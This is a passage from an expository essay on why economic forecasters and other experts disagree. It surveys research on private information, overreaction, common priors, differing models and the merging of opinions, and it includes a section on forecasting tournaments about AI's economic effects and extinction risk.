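In 2008 and 2009, dispersion rose until 11 months before the end of the year and only then began to fall. The estimated precision of forecasters' initial forecasts dropped from 322 to about 9. Giacomini and colleagues think forecasters abandoned their models and looked for new ones, which Bayes' rule with a fixed model doesn't allow. In those years, the approaches of Patton and Timmermann and of Andrade and Le Bihan both fitted better than Giacomini and colleagues' approach.

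Similarly, Conrad and Lahiri found that during Europe's inflation surge, disagreement in the ZEW survey about inflation in 2021 and 2022 grew as each year went on, even though more data were coming in. It peaked in November.

Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Using individual forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they summarized each person's inflation forecasts at all horizons with two numbers, the long-run forecast and the difference between the long run and now. They split these numbers into a part that is fixed for each forecaster, a part that moves with news common to everyone, and a part specific to one forecaster at one time. They interpret these parts as long-term beliefs, public information and private information, and they let forecasters respond to the same public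 news by different amounts.

In normal times, forecasters disagree about the long run mostly because they hold different long-term beliefs, and about the near future mostly because they have different private information. In recessions and periods of high uncertainty, different responses to public news become the largest source of disagreement at every horizon. After the financial crisis, for example, some economists expected the Federal Reserve's bond purchases to cause runaway inflation, while others expected years of low inflation like Japan's. They also disagreed about how strongly unemployment affects inflation. They could disagree without private information because the Fed had announced its purchases.

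Ahn and Farmer find a larger role for differing information than Patton and Timmermann did, at least over short horizons. But their "private information" is whatever is left over after the fixed and common parts are removed, so it includes adjustments a forecaster makes on a hunch one quarter and mistakes in her spreadsheet. A safer conclusion is that something specific to each forecaster matters in the short run, and that this could be information.

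### Whether forecasters update rationally

The models above mostly assume that forecasters use Bayes' rule correctly. Economists test this by checking whether a forecaster's revisions predict her errors, which they should not do if she is rational. If her forecasts tend to be too high after she raises them, she is *overreacting* to news, and if they tend to be too low, she is *underreacting*.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found in 2015 that the average forecast underreacts to new information, as one would expect if forecasters are rational and have different information. Farah's and Georg's first forecasts, for example, average 3%, but someone who had seen both their surveys would forecast 3.33%. Farah and Georg each give the right weight to one survey, but the average of two surveys is more reliable than either and should get more weight, so the average forecast moves too little.

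The same test gives a different result for individual forecasters. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues reported in 2020 that individuals in the Survey of Professional Forecasters tend to overreact, which rational forecasters wouldn't do even if they had different information. Conrad and Lahiri also found overreaction at most horizons in the ZEW survey. They cite a 2020 study by Lahiri and Yongchen Zhao that found overreaction was common but less widespread than Bordalo and colleagues had suggested.

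Adam and colleagues studied which news forecasters overreact to. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions for the current quarter and the next four, so they could compare each published figure with what a forecaster had predicted. The difference is the public news she received. They calculated it for 14 variables, such as unemployment and housing starts, using data that end in 2016 and go back to 1968 for some variables. They then divided each forecast revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the forecaster's previous belief and a remainder, and checked which parts predicted her errors.

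Forecasters stuck too closely to their previous beliefs for every variable at every horizon studied. They underreacted to public news in most cases and overreacted to other news in the vast majority. Adam and colleagues show that forecasters could make all of these errors because they think their private information is more reliable than it is. By their estimates, forecasters understate the standard deviation of the noise in that information by a factor of two to five.

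The effect on disagreement can be large. Suppose a forecaster's prior has a variance of 1 and her private signal has noise with a standard deviation of 2. By the formula used for Farah and Georg, she should give the signal a weight of 20%. If she mistakenly thinks the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she will give it 50%. Among many such forecasters, the standard deviation of their forecasts would be 1 point instead of 0.4, though their information would be the same in both cases.

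Adam and colleagues calculated how forecasters' errors would change if they had responded to the average private signal instead of their own. Errors fell, as expected if each person's signal contains noise that averaging removes. Private information therefore seems to contribute to disagreement among forecasters, but much of its effect may come from people trusting it too much. This is evidence that economists know different things and reason imperfectly about what they know.

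These results are in tension with Giacomini and colleagues' finding that Bayesian updating fits the data well in normal years. The two studies used different surveys and made different assumptions about private information, which the earlier one didn't include separately. But both found that forecasters hold their initial views with more confidence than is justified.

### Whether forecasters publish what they believe

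Forecasters may also publish numbers they don't believe. In a 2023 paper that Conrad and Lahiri cite, Luca Gemmi and Rosen Valchev suggest that strategic incentives may drive survey forecasts. A forecaster who wants to be noticed has a reason to publish a number that differs from other forecasts.

Suppose that ten forecasters all think inflation has a 60% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 3%. Newspapers divide their praise equally among those who get it right. If the other nine publish 2%, the tenth can expect 6% of the praise by joining them (a tenth of 60%) but 30% by publishing 3%. She would publish 3% although she agrees with the other nine. An observer would see a disagreement and might also conclude that she had overreacted to something.

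Other incentives lead forecasters to make similar predictions. An analyst who is wrong may keep her job if everyone else was wrong too, but not if she was wrong alone. The evidence on this herding is mixed. According to Giacomini and colleagues, one early study ruled it out, while later ones found signs of it among less experienced forecasters and those at banks and industrial companies.

Some forecasters may mind errors in one direction more than the other, like the pension fund's adviser in the earlier example, and so always publish forecasts on the high or the low side. That could explain why the same people are always optimists, even if all forecasters had the same information, priors and models. Carlos Capistrán and Allan Timmermann estimated in 2009 that roughly half the forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were like this. Even after allowing for it, more than 30% of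 forecasters had a constant bias, so it explains only part of their persistent optimism or pessimism.

Strategy probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. Forecasters also disagree in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where anonymity prevents them from winning praise by standing out. However, they may submit the same numbers they have given to clients.

### Telling different models from different information

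Thomas Sargent, one of the economists who developed rational expectations in macroeconomics, warned in 2008 that it is hard to tell from data whether people's beliefs differ because they have different models or because they have the same model and different information. Lipman's theorem shows a similar problem for beliefs at a single moment. Researchers who study forecasts can do better because they follow the same people over time and know what information became public and when, but each study depends on an assumption.

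Patton and Timmermann assume that the normal level of growth or inflation is fixed. If it drifts, different information can also produce long-run disagreement, as Andrade and colleagues showed. Ahn and Farmer identify private information by elimination. Adam and colleagues improve on this by observing the public news directly, but they too infer private information from what remains.

The Bloomberg data are the best response to Sargent's warning, because forecasters with different information but the same model would have had many chances to learn from each other's posted forecasts. Giacomini told the American Economic Association in 2020 that giving people the right information is not enough "if someone has biased lenses". The Bloomberg data can't show what the lenses are, or rule out that some forecasters had private information and the others failed to infer it. But they are strong evidence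 against the combination of a shared model, honest forecasts and perfect reasoning.

A more direct method is for researchers to supply the information themselves. Conrad and co-authors did this at the end of 2022 with the ZEW's forecasters, who had different stories about German inflation in 2023. One group thought it would stay high, and that further interest rate rises and a recession would hurt the stock market. The researchers gave forecasters information about the future path of inflation and asked again for their stock market forecasts. How the forecasters revised them depended on which story they had believed beforehand.

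## Different starting beliefs and different models of the economy

The ZEW's forecasters responded differently to the same news about inflation because they had started with different stories. A defender of perfect rationality can accept this if perfect reasoners may start with different stories. Elena and Diego could then read the same studies and still disagree, without either of them making a mistake or missing a fact. If perfect reasoners must all start from the same beliefs, a disagreement like theirs means that at least one of them has made an error.

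### Why tastes are personal and probabilities are not

Economists don't ask people to justify their tastes, such as a preference for tea. In 1995, Morris asked why they don't treat the probabilities people assign to events the same way. Aumann had defended the assumption of a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs, in 1987, but Morris examined the usual defenses and was not persuaded.

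Savage's conditions for rational choice don't require people to have a common prior. They require only that each person's own choices be consistent. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if there is a recession than $100 if there is a boom must make the same choice when the prize is $200. Anyone who argues that rationality requires a common prior therefore has to add a principle to the theory and defend it separately.

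Another defense is that people live in the same world and learn from the same record, so their probabilities should end up the same. That is plausible for dice or car accidents, where the record is long and conditions hardly change. It is much less plausible for a company selling shares for the first time, or for a tariff of a size that nobody alive has seen. The argument also concerns what people will believe after enough evidence, which may never arrive, and gives no reason for them to have started with the same beliefs.

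The defense of common priors that economists find most persuasive is Aumann's practical argument that a theory may rule out almost nothing if priors can differ freely. But a model with different priors makes definite predictions once the theorist specifies those priors. Theorists have similar freedom in common-prior models, because they choose what private information each person has, and usually nobody can check that choice.

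### Gul's objection and Aumann's reply

In 1998 Gul and Aumann argued in *Econometrica* about whether the common prior assumption means anything. Gul objected that Harsanyi's lottery never takes place. The managers of two firms already know their own costs when the analysis begins, just as two economists already have their educations. They have current beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a compact way to describe them. Savage gave probabilities a meaning by tying them to choices between bets, but nobody chooses between bets before she has learned anything about herself. So it isn't clear what it would mean for two people's probabilities at that moment to be equal.

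Aumann replied that one can state the common prior assumption in terms of current beliefs alone. Hellman describes two ways of doing this, the simpler of which uses bets. Two people's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when no bet between them exists that both would expect to profit from, whatever either has privately learned. Lipman's two agents, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and no private information, fail this test. If they bet a dollar at even odds, each expects to gain 33 cents.

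The other way, due to the game theorist Dov Samet, is to keep asking people what they expect each other to say. When the die shows 2, the one of Gul's two gamblers who heard "even" gives a high number a probability of 2/3. The one who heard "prime" doesn't know what she heard, and his best guess at her answer is 4/9. Her best guess at his guess is 14/27, or about 0.52. If the questions begin with his answer instead, the sequence starts 1/3, 5/9, 13/27 (about 0.48). Both sequences converge to 1/2, the probability the gamblers shared before they heard anything. For Lipman's two agents, one sequence stays at 2/3 forever and the other at 1/3. Samet proved that the sequences converge to the same number if and only if there is a common prior.

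Lipman makes the same point using a theorem by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir. People's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs and so on without end, determine whether they have a common prior, so nobody has to imagine an earlier stage.

So Aumann was right that the common prior assumption has testable content, but that doesn't show that anyone should satisfy it. If a test detects that Elena's and Diego's beliefs don't fit a common prior, the result gives neither of them a reason to change those beliefs.

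### Hanson's argument about where priors come from

Hanson tried to supply the reason. In his summary on Overcoming Bias, he starts by observing that a prior must come from somewhere, and that some origins are worse than others. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back.

To make this precise, he imagines each person before they know which prior they will get. At this stage they hold what he calls a *pre-prior*, which assigns probabilities both to how the world might be and to who might get which prior. He then requires that a person who learns who got which prior end up with exactly the probabilities in the prior they received.

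Suppose Elena gives a strong spending effect a probability of 1/2 and Diego gives it 1/5, and that their upbringings could just as easily have given each the other's prior. Hanson's condition then requires Elena to think that a strong effect is 1/2 likely if she gets the higher prior and 1/5 likely if she gets the lower one. But if her upbringing has nothing to do with how government spending works, learning which prior it gave her shouldn't change her probability at all. She can satisfy the condition only by believing that her upbringing was somehow more likely to give her the higher prior if the effect is strong, and Diego has to believe the same about his own upbringing. Hanson calls this belief "my prior had special origins" and points out that it fits badly with what people know about genes and culture. Elena and Diego would not need this belief if they shared a prior.

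This is the best argument for a common prior, but it has two weaknesses. Gul's objection applies to it even more strongly, because it needs a stage earlier than the one he found meaningless. It also doesn't establish which prior the two should share. A person can see that 1/2 and 1/5 can't both be right and still not know what should replace them.

The beliefs economists bring to a new study are also not quite priors in Hanson's sense, which belong to someone who "would initially know nothing about anything". Elena's 1/2 comes from decades of reading, teaching and living through recessions, and different experiences can reasonably leave Diego at 1/5. But this means their disagreement comes from different information, and they could remove it by exchanging opinions if they were perfect reasoners who trusted each other.

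### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

Philosophers have a similar dispute that doesn't depend on imaginary lotteries. *Uniqueness* is the view that any body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a claim, while *permissivism* is the view that it sometimes justifies several. If uniqueness is true of probabilities, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence can't disagree, even if neither knows the other exists.

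The best-known argument for uniqueness comes from the philosopher Roger White, who asked in 2005 what would be wrong with forming beliefs by taking a pill. Suppose the evidence on tariffs allows a reasonable person to believe either that they will raise inflation or that they won't. One pill produces the first belief, another produces the second, and you pick one without looking. This seems no better than tossing a coin, yet by the permissivist's standard you have done nothing wrong, because the evidence permits either belief. White concluded that if you thought the evidence left both beliefs open, you would have no reason to hold either. Hanson's brain probe draws on the same intuition, that a belief with an arbitrary origin doesn't deserve your confidence.

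A strong argument for permissivism is that evidence supports a conclusion only in combination with starting beliefs, and nobody has found a neutral set of starting beliefs. Treating all possibilities as equally likely isn't neutral, because the result depends on how you describe the possibilities. Keynes discussed puzzles of this kind in 1921, and the simple multiplier from his later work gives an example. If households spend a fraction c of each extra dollar, the multiplier is 1/(1 − c). Suppose two people know only that c is between 0 and 0.8, so that the multiplier is between 1 and 5. One treats every value of c as equally likely and finds a 37.5% chance that the multiplier is above 2, because that requires c to be above 0.5. The other treats every value of the multiplier as equally likely and gets 75%, even though they have the same information and neither has been careless.

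Permissivism seems the more realistic view for the questions economists argue about. A correct starting point may exist, as believers in uniqueness hold, but economists can't use it in their forecasts until someone finds it. But under permissivism, an economist who admits that her colleague's starting point was as reasonable as her own needs a reason for giving it no weight. Preferring her own because it is hers is easier to justify for tastes than for probabilities.

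### How far different priors can take people

Different priors cannot explain every disagreement. Suppose that before seeing any surveys, Farah expects inflation of 2% next year and Georg expects 3%, and each knows the other's prior. As before, their priors have a variance of 1, Farah's survey finds 3%, Georg's finds 5%, and both surveys are as reliable as the priors. Farah forecasts 2.5% and Georg 4%, a gap of 1.5 points. They then tell each other their forecasts, and each works out the other's survey result. Farah moves to the average of 2, 3 and 5, which is 3.33%, and Georg to the average of 3, 3 and 5, which is 3.67%. The remaining gap of a third of a point comes entirely from their priors.

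Hellman proved a general version of this. If two people's expectations of some quantity are common knowledge, the gap between them equals the gap between the expectations calculated from a particular matched pair of their priors. Private information adds nothing to it. If the priors are the same, the gap is zero, which is Aumann's theorem. Hellman also showed that if it is common knowledge that one person's expectation is at least as high as the other's, it can't be common knowledge that the gap is larger than the priors allow.

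Public evidence can widen as well as narrow the gap between two people's priors, so the gap has to be measured after both have updated on that evidence. Elena's 1/2 and Diego's 1/5 are 30 percentage points apart. After the study that found a boom, their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, which are 33 points apart.

The gap also depends on the question. Two people with very different priors about government spending may have identical expectations about wheat prices, and then they can't openly disagree about wheat. Hellman's result therefore partly answers the complaint that anything can happen without a common prior, but it only limits how far people can disagree given their priors, not the priors themselves.

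Mathematical results differ on how unusual a common prior is among all the beliefs people could have, and they are not evidence about economists. Hellman found that common priors should be extremely rare, apart from one special class of cases. Lipman found that any beliefs can be approximated as closely as you like by beliefs consistent with a common prior, although he had reservations about the measure of closeness this requires.

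### Kurz's changing economy

Some theorists allow rational people to hold different models, but not just any model. Mordecai Kurz of Stanford thought the economy itself makes this necessary. In *Beauty Contests Under Private Information and Diverse Beliefs*, Kurz (2006) argues that technology and institutions change faster than anyone can learn about them. People can learn a great deal from the data about how the economy has behaved on average, but they can never determine exactly how it works now.

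In Mordecai Kurz's theory of *rational beliefs*, a person's model has to agree with the long-run statistics. Suppose growth has averaged 2% over many decades. Rhea thinks a new technology has raised it to 3% for the next few years, while Sam thinks the last boom is over and expects 1%. The long-run average doesn't show who is right, because they disagree about how the present differs from it. But Rhea can't expect 3% every year. Over the decades, her optimistic forecasts have to balance her pessimistic ones, or her model will contradict the public record.

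Kurz also made the same complaint about discipline against models with private information. Such models can "prove" almost anything, he argued, because nobody observes the information, whereas surveys record what people forecast. He asked what private data about national output or interest rates could be, when forecasters say that they use published figures and are eager to publicize their own views. This is a fair challenge to theories such as Woodford's, but Kurz put it too strongly, since Adam and colleagues found signs that forecasters do know different things, at least about the next few quarters.

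Kurz's restriction also fits poorly with how forecasters behave. Rational beliefs rule out permanent optimism, but Patton and Timmermann found the same people among the most optimistic year after year. Eighteen years of forecasts may be too short to show that anyone violates the restriction, since it allows long spells of optimism. Still, the pattern looks more like a fixed difference in outlook than a series of different guesses about the present.

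### Reasoners who leave things out

*Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) starts from the fact that no one's model includes everything. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan for every possible detail of the universe, and recommended working with a small world that keeps what matters. People differ in what they keep. In one of the paper's examples, a stock analyst studies a company's debts and profits while a chartist studies past movements in its share price, and each leaves out most of what the other uses.

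An invented story about inflation, based on their simplest numerical example, illustrates the consequences. Suppose inflation surges only when demand is strong and supply is disrupted. Each happens half the time, independently of the other. Petra's model contains only demand, and Quentin's contains only supply. Both have studied the whole historical record, so Petra knows that half the periods of strong demand brought a surge, and Quentin knows the same about supply disruptions. Both can see the current state of demand and supply.

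| Demand | Supply | Does inflation surge? | Petra's probability | Quentin's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Disrupted | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong | Normal | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| Weak | Disrupted | No | 0 | 1/2 |
| Weak | Normal | No | 0 | 0 |

When demand is strong and supply is normal, Petra says 1/2 and Quentin says 0, even though they have the same information and both began with a probability of 1/4. Telling each other their opinions doesn't end their disagreement. Petra can infer from Quentin's 0 that supply is normal, but she already knew that and doesn't think it matters.

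The top row is more worrying. Petra and Quentin agree, but both say 1/2 when a surge is certain, so an outsider who averaged their opinions would be wrong too. Mailath and Samuelson show that this can happen generally when models differ, and that people with different models usually don't reach the same belief. They also show that if the models have enough in common, exchanging views leads people to similar beliefs, even if some models include strange extra elements. Under further conditions, the average of those beliefs comes close to the right answer.

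The paper gives Petra and Quentin different models rather than different priors because this puts some limits on their beliefs. They may leave out different variables, but each must be right about the variables in his or her own model, and they must agree about the probability of anything that appears in both models.

This is a recognizable picture of an economic dispute, and unlike differing information, it explains why reading the same data doesn't change people's minds. But it gives up part of perfect rationality. Petra never considers that supply might matter, although she could quickly learn that it does from the record she has studied. Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that their reasoners are "dogmatic in their models". A perfect reasoner would give Quentin's model some probability and raise it in light of the evidence.

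### Two firms that both think they are the better one

In *Rational Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026) keep more of the usual standard of rationality. Their agents know everything that can be learned from the past about how a group performs, and disagree only about who in the group performs well.

In their example, two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. One has an 80% chance of low production costs and the other a 20% chance. The firms have records of many similar pairs, but the records don't name the firms. Both firms had low costs in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), exactly one did in 68%, and neither did in 16%.

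These figures are enough to recover the two success rates. The average number of low-cost firms in a pair is 0.68 + 2 × 0.16 = 1, so the rates add up to 1. The chance that both firms have low costs, 0.16, is the product of the rates. The only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.8 and 0.2. Al-Najjar and Uhlig prove a similar result for any number of individuals, provided that their outcomes are independent.

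A firm cannot learn from any amount of such data whether its own success rate is 0.8 or 0.2. Each firm may think it is the better one without contradicting the records. They can't both be right, and if each is certain, the success rates they claim for themselves add up to 1.6.

This affects what they do. Each firm privately learns its cost of entry, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A firm that enters alone earns 1 if its production costs are low and 1/4 if they are high. If both enter and only one has low costs, that firm earns 1 and its rival earns nothing. If both have low costs, each earns 4/9, and if both have high costs, each earns 1/9.

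A firm that thinks it has an even chance of being the better one expects to earn 0.625 if it enters alone and 0.43 if its rival also enters. If both firms enter whenever their entry cost is below a, then a = (1 − a) × 0.625 + a × 0.43, which gives a = 0.52. A firm that is certain it is the better one expects 0.85 and 0.73 instead, which raises a to 0.76. Two confident firms therefore enter about three-quarters of the time instead of about half, and the total profit they can expect after entry costs falls from 0.27 to 0.15.

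Some of this applies to economists. Al-Najjar and Uhlig mention academics who know that papers take longer than planned but still expect their own to be quick, and they expect such biases to be most common in fields where people's results vary widely. An economist could know that most theories of inflation have forecast badly and still think hers is the exception, and each of her rivals could think the same of their own. If all the theories had similar records, economists could not rationally favor their own by as much. If firms' success rates were 0.55 and 0.45, for example, no firm could rationally put its own chance of success above 55%.

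But the records in the example are anonymous, whereas anyone can look up which economic theory made which predictions, so repeated failures count against a particular theory. The comparison works best for a theory that has made few clear predictions, because there is almost no record to check.

The theory also does little to explain the content of most disputes. The firms disagree only about which of them is better, whereas the Clark Center's panelists disagreed about how tariffs affect inflation. That is a question about the economy as a whole, the kind of thing Al-Najjar and Uhlig assume people have learned.

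It is also doubtful that the confident firms are rational. The records neither refute nor support a firm's belief that it is the better one, and the firm knows that its rival is in the same position. Hanson would ask each firm why its own optimism is a better guide than its rival's.

### Two camps that had reasons to agree

Starting beliefs may explain a current dispute about AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces forecasts that the economist Tom Cunningham collected. Almost all the economists expected AI's effect on economic growth to be below 3% a year, while people close to the AI industry expected a much larger effect, in some cases as much as 30%. Both sides had argued their case at length.

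The article's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a strong record of short-range prediction, and 80 experts in fields that included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than economists and technologists. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The participants shared their arguments, and they had a reason to understand the other group because they could win rewards for predicting what it would say. The median superforecaster's estimated probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's was 25% at both the start and the end.

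Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion also did not materially move either side on the tournament's main subject, threats to humanity's survival.

In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, on which the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100, not how it would affect growth. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers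 and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger, and they hadn't learned of that attention from the skeptics.

By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often been fatal to others when they arrived, as humans were to many large mammals. The two sides also differed over how much to trust a multi-step theoretical argument. In Bayesian terms, the first difference is in priors and the second is in likelihood ratios.

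One explanation for such stand-offs, given in Asterisk, is that the arguments are weak. Suppose two people hear an argument for explosive growth, and both judge it 1.5 times as likely to look this convincing if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the one who gave explosive growth a 2.5% chance should move to 3.7%, and the one who gave it 25% should move to 33%. Both have then responded correctly, but they are still far apart. On this account, people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, mostly unrelated to AI, which a few months of debate can't outweigh.

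The weakness of the arguments explains why they didn't persuade anyone, but not why learning the other side's opinions didn't. If the participants had been perfect reasoners with a common prior, learning that many careful people put the probability at 25% would itself have been strong evidence. So the participants either had different priors before seeing any evidence, thought the other side was worse at judging such questions, or were not reasoning perfectly.

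Karger and colleagues lean towards imperfect reasoning as the explanation. They think the result fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much long-range risk other people saw. Different priors could explain the extreme forecasts just as well, but they less naturally explain why people misjudged others' opinions, so the second finding is better evidence for imperfect reasoning.

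Track records might have shown whose starting point was better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-run risk. The experts did better on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. These results are some reason to move towards the experts' views on how fast AI improves. They are weaker evidence about growth, because a person can be surprised by AI's abilities and still expect power shortages or slow adoption to limit growth.

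In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. Typical economists and technologists differ less than the tournament would suggest. The dramatic forecasts in Cunningham's chart came from people who had published a case for them and who are probably not typical of their professions.

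Economists also disagree about AI, sometimes while using the same model. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Both papers take their inputs from published research, but from different studies.

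## When more data does not end a disagreement

Ten years of productivity figures should show whether Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect or Aghion and Bunel's was closer to the truth. One defense of the common prior assumes that enough shared evidence will settle every disagreement this way. If that is right, different starting beliefs could explain disagreements about new subjects such as AI, but not those that have lasted decades.

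### When shared evidence produces agreement

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains a theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, that supports this hope. Two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data. If they agree about which events are possible, even if they disagree about how likely those events are, each can be certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will converge.

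The lecture's example is a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A skeptic starts out expecting heads with a probability of 1/9, and an optimist with a probability of 8/9. Each treats their prior as if it were nine earlier tosses, so after n tosses with k heads their probabilities for the next toss are:

- skeptic: (k + 1)/(n + 9)
- optimist: (k + 8)/(n + 9)

After n tosses, the skeptic's and the optimist's estimates of the chance of heads differ by 7/(n + 9), regardless of how many tosses land heads. The gap starts at 78 percentage points. After 100 tosses with 65 heads, the skeptic's estimate is 61% and the optimist's is 67%. In QuantEcon's simulation, 600 tosses gave 386 heads, which brings the estimates to 63.5% and 64.7%.

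Agreement about the coin's long-run share of heads takes longer than agreement about the next toss. After those 600 tosses, they still differed by 23 percentage points on the probability that this share lies above a particular threshold. Whether they count as agreeing therefore depends on whether the question is about the next toss or the long run.

Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, says the theorem applies to rational agents who are "not too opinionated". A person who is completely certain that the coin is fair is too opinionated. She gives zero odds to the coin being biased, and because Bayes' rule multiplies odds, they stay at zero whatever the evidence. She will therefore put the 386 heads down to luck, although a fair coin would produce that many less than once in a billion attempts. Petra, whose model of inflation had no place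 for supply, would likewise never come to believe that supply mattered.

A perfect reasoner could try to avoid lasting disagreement by ruling nothing out, but this is not easy because an endless stream of data can follow too many possible patterns. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that failure to merge is typical among all the beliefs people could hold, and that theorists who want agreement must add restrictions that rationality doesn't supply. This result, like Hellman's on how rare common priors are, is not evidence about economists.

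### Agreeing about the data but not about what they mean

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about future observations, but economists mostly argue about causes. Elena and Diego could both expect six in ten future studies to find that towns with federal money boomed, and still disagree about whether government spending has a strong effect.

It can be rational to distrust a study because of what it found. Suppose Elena and Diego both think there is a 20% chance that a study's method is faulty and would report a strong effect regardless of the truth, and that otherwise the study gets the answer right. The study reports a strong effect. Elena, who thought a strong effect was 50% likely, raises her estimate of the chance that the method is faulty to 33%. Diego, who thought a strong effect was only 20% likely, raises his to 56%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, though Diego may appear to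 be dismissing evidence he dislikes.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, asked whether unlimited data would remove differences of this kind. In one of their examples, economists see an estimate showing that peers influence people's behavior. Those who already think such effects are small are more likely to judge the data or method unreliable.

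In their model, two people see the same endless series of signals but are unsure how the signals relate to the truth. For Elena and Diego, each signal is a study that finds either a boom or no boom. Unlimited studies reveal exactly one thing, the long-run share that find a boom, which can be called ρ. If π is a person's prior for a strong effect, their probability for it settles at

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × R(ρ))

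Here R(ρ) is how likely the person thought the share ρ would be if the effect is weak, divided by how likely they thought it would be if the effect is strong. With more than two possibilities, the formula has one such term for each alternative to a strong effect. This is Bayes' rule applied to a single observation, ρ. If R(ρ) is zero, the person becomes certain of a strong effect. If R(ρ) is 1, the formula reduces to π, and the person's belief doesn't change.

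In an invented case modeled on the paper's main example, Elena is 99% sure that between 69% and 71% of studies get the answer right, meaning that they find a boom if the effect is strong and no boom if it is weak. Diego is 99% sure that the figure is between 79% and 81%. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the findings are unrelated to the effect, in which case every share of booms is equally likely.

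| Long-run share of studies that find a boom | Elena's probability of a strong effect | Diego's |
|---|---|---|
| Before any studies | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 20% |

If 60% of studies find a boom, which neither of them expected from informative studies, both conclude that the studies are uninformative. R(ρ) is then 1, so their priors of 1/2 and 1/5 do not change, however many studies appear. They also agree that 60% of future studies will find a boom, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires.

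If 70% of the studies find a boom, Elena becomes almost certain of a strong effect, while Diego decides that they are worthless. Before any study appears, Elena is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that Diego won't, and Diego thinks the same about her.

The standard model of learning avoids this by assuming that people know exactly how reliable the signals are. If Elena and Diego were both certain that each study is right 70% of the time, a long-run share of 60% would convince them both of a strong effect, because it is closer to 70% than to 30%. But that share would be practically impossible under either theory, and they would never ask whether they were wrong about the studies' reliability. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unappealing. They compare the situation to that of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear program. Radioactive residue at three sites is alarming, but residue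 in every building in the country suggests a problem with the instruments.

More data can even undo an agreement. After ten studies, seven of which found a boom, Elena would be at 96% and Diego at 97%, because ten studies are too few to tell a 70% success rate from an 80% one. After a thousand studies with 700 booms, Diego would know that the rate isn't 80%, so he would stop trusting the studies and return to 20%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is generally a long middle period in which beliefs are close, even if they later diverge.

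Their main theorem is that for any version of the standard model, one can add an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about the signals that leaves both people almost certain they will end up far apart. The effect of a small doubt depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall as the share of booms moves away from what they expected. If they fall as fast as a normal distribution does, small doubts cause only small disagreements. If they fall slowly, disagreement remains, but its size depends on how differently the two people see the studies. For one slowly falling curve in the paper, two people who both start at 1/2 would each expect a final gap of about 4 points if one expects studies to be right 70% of the time and the other 80%. If they expected 60% and 90%, the gap would be about 26 points.

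So even unlimited data may not end a disagreement between perfect reasoners, but they need unusual beliefs to disagree as completely as they do in the table. Elena must be almost sure that she knows how reliable a whole field of research is to within one percentage point, and Diego must be equally sure of a different figure. Few economists could have good reason to be that sure.

### Models that imply the same observations

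Elena and Diego get stuck at a share of 60% because every theory they still take seriously makes that share equally likely. Economists call this a problem of *identification*. Data identify a feature of the economy, such as the effect of spending on output, if different values of that feature would produce different data. When two models imply the same observations, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no amount of those observations can favor either one.

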